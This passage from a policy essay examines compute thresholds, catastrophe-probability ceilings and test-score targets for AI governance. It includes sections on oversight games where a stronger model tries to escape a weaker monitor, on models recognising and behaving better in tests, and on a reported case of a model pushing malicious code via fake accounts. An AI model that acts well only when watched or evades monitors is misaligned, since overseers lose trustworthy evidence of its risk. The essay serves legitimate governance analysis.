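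**Models use more computing when people run them.** Since 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models usually do better the longer they work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

effective OOMs = OOMs of training compute + 0.7 × OOMs of extra computing at the time of use

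A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). By the same formula, a model trained with a tenth of the European threshold's computing would need only about 27 times the usual computing for each answer to match one at the threshold.

The amount of training that extra computing at run time can replace depends on the task. Extra computing helps most where people can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many methods eventually stop improving however much they get. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times more computing usually cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.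 Users also have to pay for the extra computing every time, so few people could run a model at 10,000 times the normal cost. That limits how widely people could misuse it, but a person who wants to design one weapon may need only a few very good answers.

Ord wrote when reports suggested that developers had stopped getting much from larger training runs. Developers have since done much larger ones, and Grok 4 used more than 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4, so training compute is still of some use to regulators. But Ord's main objection doesn't depend on training having stalled. Regulators could count the computing used for answers toward the threshold, but the same model would then be above it for one customer and below it for another. The law would then regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous models, which is much harder to enforce. Ord suggests keeping the high threshold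 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that developers have trained to make good use of extra computing.

**Developers build new models from old ones.** They can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on selected data. They can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos examined how much compute these methods save and whether the laws count it.

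- Fine-tuning measurably improves a model's general performance once it uses more than about 14 percent of the original training compute. They recommended counting it above 15 percent, which the American executive order did not clearly do. The AI Act already counts "cumulative" compute.
- Distillation and similar methods can save up to a factor of ten. A developer might produce a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ from scratch, and neither law made clear whether the original model's compute counted if that model was itself below the threshold.
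- Enlarging a trained model saves 20 to 76 percent. At the top of that range, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations needs 4.8 × 10²⁴, less than half of the EU's figure.

Legislators can close some of these gaps. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. But fixes like this add another number to set. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their own percentages come from experiments designed for other purposes.

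### A measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the fullest case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. She wrote that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP" (quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos). She concluded that the thresholds were unlikely to reduce risk. If governments use them anyway, she would prefer a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

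Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk and argued that it should not decide on its own what a developer must do. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is useful for this because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders with access to the records can check it. It also rises with cost, so a threshold does not affect small companies and most researchers.

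Hooker and her opponents disagree less than it seems from their titles, because a number can be a bad measure of risk and still be a useful filter. Its usefulness depends on which mistakes it makes. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model more closely or discovers the mistake. More efficient algorithms, longer computing at the time of use and models derived from existing ones all make this more likely. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds was therefore strongest in 2023 and has weakened each year that the thresholds have stayed the same. It is stronger in the EU, where the Commission can apply the rules to models below the threshold, than in California, where officials can only recommend a new definition.

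Hooker's moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning tested one version, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But it would also release models from scrutiny because someone else had trained a bigger one. If the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that figure grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ in two years. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be covered at the start but exempt two years later, though the later one would be no safer and probably more capable. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator that wants to watch the most advanced models, but not one that fears a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, which stays just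 as dangerous when better models exist.

### Whether developers stay just below the line

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, warned in 2024 that the EU's threshold would encourage companies to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them less dangerous. There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer doing this. DeepSeek's V3 was well under the EU threshold, but the company had a limited supply of chips, which gave it a strong reason to use less computing power anyway. The leading developers have gone far past both thresholds, some of them more than once.

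This is weak evidence that nobody has gamed the thresholds, because outsiders could hardly tell if someone had. Economists detect this kind of behaviour by looking for bunching, such as an unusual number of people who report incomes just below the point where a tax starts. Doing the same for AI would require good data on training compute, but outside estimates based on test scores are typically off by a factor of about two. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could easily look like one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵, so a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would be very hard to detect.

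Developers also have little reason to limit training compute just to stay under a threshold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would save only a small fraction of that by avoiding the paperwork, and it would give up capability that it could sell. Most leading developers test their models anyway. A smaller company whose model would otherwise be just above 10²⁵ has more reason to stay under the threshold, and there will be more such companies as training gets cheaper.

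Nvidia, by contrast, could not sell a chip above the limit in China without a licence that officials would probably refuse, so staying just below it was worth billions of dollars. The company had the A800 on sale within about a month of the 2022 rule. Nvidia thus gamed the number quickly and openly when it worked as a limit, but no one has detected gaming where the same kind of number worked as a trigger.

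### From a trigger to a global goal

A numeric global goal that restrained AI developers would be closer to the chip limits than to the AI Act in this respect. Companies would probably work harder to get around such a goal than their response to the triggers so far suggests.

The thresholds also don't define a desired outcome. The EU has no target for how many models worldwide should exceed its 10²⁵ threshold, so the rise from 30 towards 165 counts as neither success nor failure. The count mainly shows how much work regulators have.

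A threshold that triggers rules is also easier to revise than a shared global goal. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own authority, and the US government rewrote its chip limits within about a year of seeing them fail. Countries that shared a goal would probably have to agree on each change.

The evidence that computing thresholds become outdated applies better to a global goal, because algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the legal purpose of the number. Any global goal set as a number of computing operations would become outdated about as quickly as the European threshold.

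Export controls give some reason to hope that countries can coordinate. In 2005, forty countries unanimously replaced one measure of computing power with another after accepting that the old one had failed. But they were agreeing on what to withhold from other countries, and China was not one of them. Under an AI goal, China and the United States would need to accept the same number for themselves.

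## AI goals stated as a probability of catastrophe or a test score

A cap on training compute goes out of date because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. A limit on the probability of catastrophe doesn't, because it refers to the harm itself. A ceiling of one in 10,000 a year would mean the same in 2040 as today, however efficient algorithms become. It would also cover dangers that compute thresholds miss, such as small models that users run for a long time. However, the probability is hard to estimate. Test scores are much easier to obtain but less directly connected to the harm.

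### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the chance that they would lose control of a superintelligent system before they built one. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He argued that if several companies agreed on the figure, it would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

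He and three students named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the first nuclear test in 1945 because the chance of it igniting the atmosphere was so small. Accounts differ on how small. The Guardian gives his odds as slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the constant, gives less than three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that three in a million was the most risk he would accept.

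In their written calculation, a 1946 Los Alamos report, the physicists compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. They could reach this result without relying on a probability because they understood the relevant physics, but no comparable theory exists for loss of control over AI.

Engels and colleagues studied games in which a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one that tries to defeat it. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games for every one lost. With a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated escape and 51.7 percent of the time in a debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In three of the four games, oversight failed roughly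 nine times out of ten. Tegmark probably based the 90 percent chance of an existential threat he gave The Guardian on this result. But Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified and leave estimating the real risk to future work in more realistic settings.

The paper also shows why a probability needs a unit of time. If developers face the same risk *p* on each of a series of occasions, separated by an interval *τ*, the time until they have an even chance of having lost control is

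half-life = *τ* × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

If each occasion carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% after about 6,900 occasions. That takes 578 years if the occasions come once a month, but only 19 years if they come every day. A treaty that set a ceiling of "one in 10,000" without specifying per model, per year or per decade would omit the most important part of the limit.

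Tegmark's political argument is partly plausible. In the laboratory games, players cooperated when they agreed on what would trigger the disaster. Governments don't currently share a belief that AI could destroy them all, and a common estimate might change that. But many leaders of the field declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and no binding international limits followed. People who weren't persuaded by that statement would have to find a numeric estimate more convincing, and the people making the estimates still disagree.

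### How far the estimates differ

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The mean was 14.4 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on the same subject in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them study the question for weeks, but neither side changed its views much.

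The table converts the median estimates into a risk per year, assuming the risk is constant. Few respondents would accept that assumption, but a yearly ceiling requires a similar one.

| Group | Median estimate | Equivalent yearly risk | Compared with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 study | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | A sixth |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
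| AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| Concerned group in the 2023 study | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | 29 times |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The tournament's question was about extinction, for instance, while the survey of researchers included a permanent loss of power. But the two groups in the 2023 study answered the same question, and their medians differed by a factor of more than 160. All the estimates predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Newer evidence may have changed people's minds, but it hasn't produced agreement on a method.

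Small changes in wording matter too. Grace's team asked some researchers a different version of the question, about extinction or loss of power caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so the group's answers were inconsistent, though not necessarily any individual's.

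The format of the answer can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 percent among those who answered in percentages. Among others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts would probably give steadier answers, but a 750,000-fold difference suggests that many of the graduates had no definite belief for the survey to measure.

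### A ceiling of one in 10,000

One in 10,000 is a natural candidate for a ceiling because nuclear regulators already use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's supporting figure for core damage is one event per 10,000 reactor-years, and the British nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000.

Suppose governments adopted this figure as the ceiling for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and credible estimates of the current risk ran from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 a year. People who believed the lowest estimate would conclude that developers could increase the risk tenfold and stay within the ceiling, while people who believed the highest would want the risk cut by 90 percent. That cut would bring the first group's estimate down to one in a million, and they would see most of the effort as waste.

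The ceiling would therefore shift the argument from how cautious to be to whose estimate counts. Similarly, under Nardo's compute target, whoever estimated algorithmic efficiency would have had control. The seismologists who monitored the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had a similar problem, even though their uncertainty was only a factor of two and they could check their formula against explosions of known size.

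Negotiators would also have to decide what the ceiling covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a limit on one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit on several together. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same in total. Similarly, an AI ceiling that applied to each model separately would have to be far stricter than a global one. The median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 is 81. If that many new models appeared each year and each carried a risk of one in 10,000, the combined risk would be about 0.8 percent a year.

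### Risk thresholds as a guide to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, nevertheless want companies and regulators to define risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that people will accept. These limits would mainly guide where to set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and are much easier to test. Compute would remain a first filter.

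In this procedure, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map the ways a model could lead to the harm and use the map to find the capability level at which the risk would become too high. For example, a regulator might not let a model add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. If ten groups a year would seriously attempt one, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000. The capability threshold is the level at which a model would raise it by that much. If the real number of groups is 100, the allowance per group is ten times too large.

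This approach has advantages over choosing capabilities directly. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after testing an expensive model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. According to the paper, companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and focused less on how likely that was.

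But a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes low estimates easy to defend. The paper suggests having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the overall estimate. This helps if their errors are independent. With five stages and an uncertainty factor of 2.5 at each, the errors would partly cancel, and the overall estimate would typically be within a factor of about eight of the true value. But if all five assessors leaned towards the answer their employer wanted, and each was low by a factor of 2.5, the overall estimate would be almost 100 times too low.

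Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They want thresholds to serve as triggers for now, and perhaps as limits later if the estimates improve. The NRC, which had far better data, reached much the same conclusion about its safety goals in the 1980s.

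There is also no standard level of acceptable risk that could be applied to AI. A survey the paper cites found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. But for the risk to one person, many regulators use the same figure of one in a million a year, and most seem to have copied it from one another. So a probability can become a focal point, as it has in fields where engineers can calculate whether a plant or a ship meets it.

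### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, some of which would make disaster almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. A single probability averages over these choices and hides what matters most, which is how to get from the first kind of choice to the second. He became frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the probability.

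The objection is strong against survey medians. One person who answers 5 percent may think the technology is fairly safe, while another may think it is very dangerous but that governments will probably stop it in time. They would want opposite policies. A global goal could also be self-defeating, since a forecast that governments will act might bring the estimate under the ceiling and remove the reason to act.

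Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty by estimating the probability for a particular decision. Just as nuclear engineers calculate the risk for a particular plant, a company could estimate the risk of releasing a given model with given safeguards, and how much another safeguard would reduce it. But the risk from one company's model also depends on what its competitors do. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts its rivals' expected recklessness as part of the background risk, each can justify being reckless itself. A global ceiling would have to count everyone's decisions together, and Nielsen's complaint largely applies to it.

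### METR's attempt to check a claim of low risk

Anthropic and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have done something close to a trial run of such a ceiling. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the danger from its own models, the *Risk Report* (2026), which gives its ratings in words instead of numbers. It rates expected harm from known misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, as "low", and severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely". A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

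The claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests on four supporting claims, which Anthropic rates only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong in the relevant way. Several moderately well-supported claims can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, that would weaken several of the claims at once, which would be another case of common-cause failure.

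In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

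This agreement is heavily qualified, and the main reason for it will weaken as models improve. A probability may keep its meaning for decades, but each estimate of it holds only until the next model. The two organisations may not even have agreed on a quantity. One could take "low" to mean one in 10,000 and the other one in 100, and readers couldn't tell from the word alone.

METR has been less satisfied with other claims. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI systems doing research and development was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had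 already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Having a number did little to settle that dispute. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but "less than two" and "about two" give readers quite different impressions.

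METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't judge for themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, and any inspector checking a global risk ceiling would encounter it at every company.

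Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Even a forecast for the next few months is hard to bound, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly become much more capable. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement. If she is right, governments that want a probability goal should first fund the science needed to measure it.

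### Test scores as targets

A test score avoids the problem of estimating rare events. Governments could agree, for example, that companies must have special safeguards before releasing a model that exceeds a certain score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, or that every model must refuse harmful requests in at least 99.9 percent of trials. Anyone with access to the model could repeat these tests.

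Scores go out of date quickly, though. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer tell them apart. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research, and the company was less confident in its "low" rating for that danger. Treaty negotiators would have to keep replacing the tests and agree each time on which score on the new test matched the old one.

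Companies also compete over scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417, putting it second. But that score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned in the small print. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules.

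Later that month Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good models had ratings that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the average. Meta broke no law and nobody was harmed, but only publicity was at stake. Companies would put much more effort into raising a score that decided whether they could sell a product. Engels and colleagues also used the Arena's ratings to measure general ability in their work on the Compton constant, so gaming these ratings could distort an estimate of catastrophic risk.

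### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Shipyards and navies cheated on tonnage, but a cruiser weighed the same whether or not it was being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently in official emissions tests, because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model can develop this behavior in training without anyone intending it.

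Models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges and 50 percent for guessing. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer Claude models behaved better than an older one in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government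 body, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to a numeric limit. If a model recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those, then

failure rate in tests = (1 − *a*) × failure rate in real use

Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 real uses, but recognises 90 percent of tests and doesn't fail those. Testers will measure one failure in 10,000, so the model will appear to meet a ceiling of one in 10,000 when its real failure rate is ten times higher. AI testers could easily run the 30,000 or so trials needed to check that ceiling, but more trials wouldn't correct the error because they would measure only how the model behaves when tested.

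The error can also go the other way, because a model that treats a test scenario as fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Testers can't correct a score unless they know how often the model recognised the test and how it would have behaved if it hadn't. Pressure to improve the score could make this problem worse. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests, and training against a test may do both.

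Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem. METR agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. But such evidence is available only after release, and it is of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent, the world would have about a 35 percent chance of going ten years without one.

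### What nuclear and aviation experts told AI regulators

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD put the question to experts from all three fields at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises their answers. Aviation has one of the strictest numeric limits. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The participants doubted that anyone could set a similar limit for AI soon, because frontier systems keep changing, have caused few recorded accidents and can be used for almost anything.

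Others at the meeting objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history partly supports them. American regulators didn't adopt safety goals until about 30 years after the first commercial reactors. But Rasmussen's much-criticised study had already given engineers a method they could improve, so an early estimate can be useful if people expect to revise it.

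The participants also warned of "quantification bias". A probability looks like a scientific finding, so it can hide the value judgement about how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it. They thought the public and civil society should help make that judgement, and did not resolve how to stop people from gaming the measurements.

Governments and companies could start with thresholds in words and refine them into numbers as the evidence improves. They have in effect begun to do this. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could use capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most chose descriptions of capabilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise calls for companies to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add risk estimates.

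Interim wording would let governments start before they agree on a method, and they could tighten it later without pretending to have measured anything. But the words need definitions if companies are to use them the same way. In the IPCC's climate reports, "very unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 10 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely", the lowest category, means 0 to 1 percent. Even 1 percent is 100 times the ceiling of one in 10,000, so AI regulators would need new terms for much smaller risks. They would also need examples of what each term means in practice, such as the incidents or test results that should move a model from "very low" to "low".
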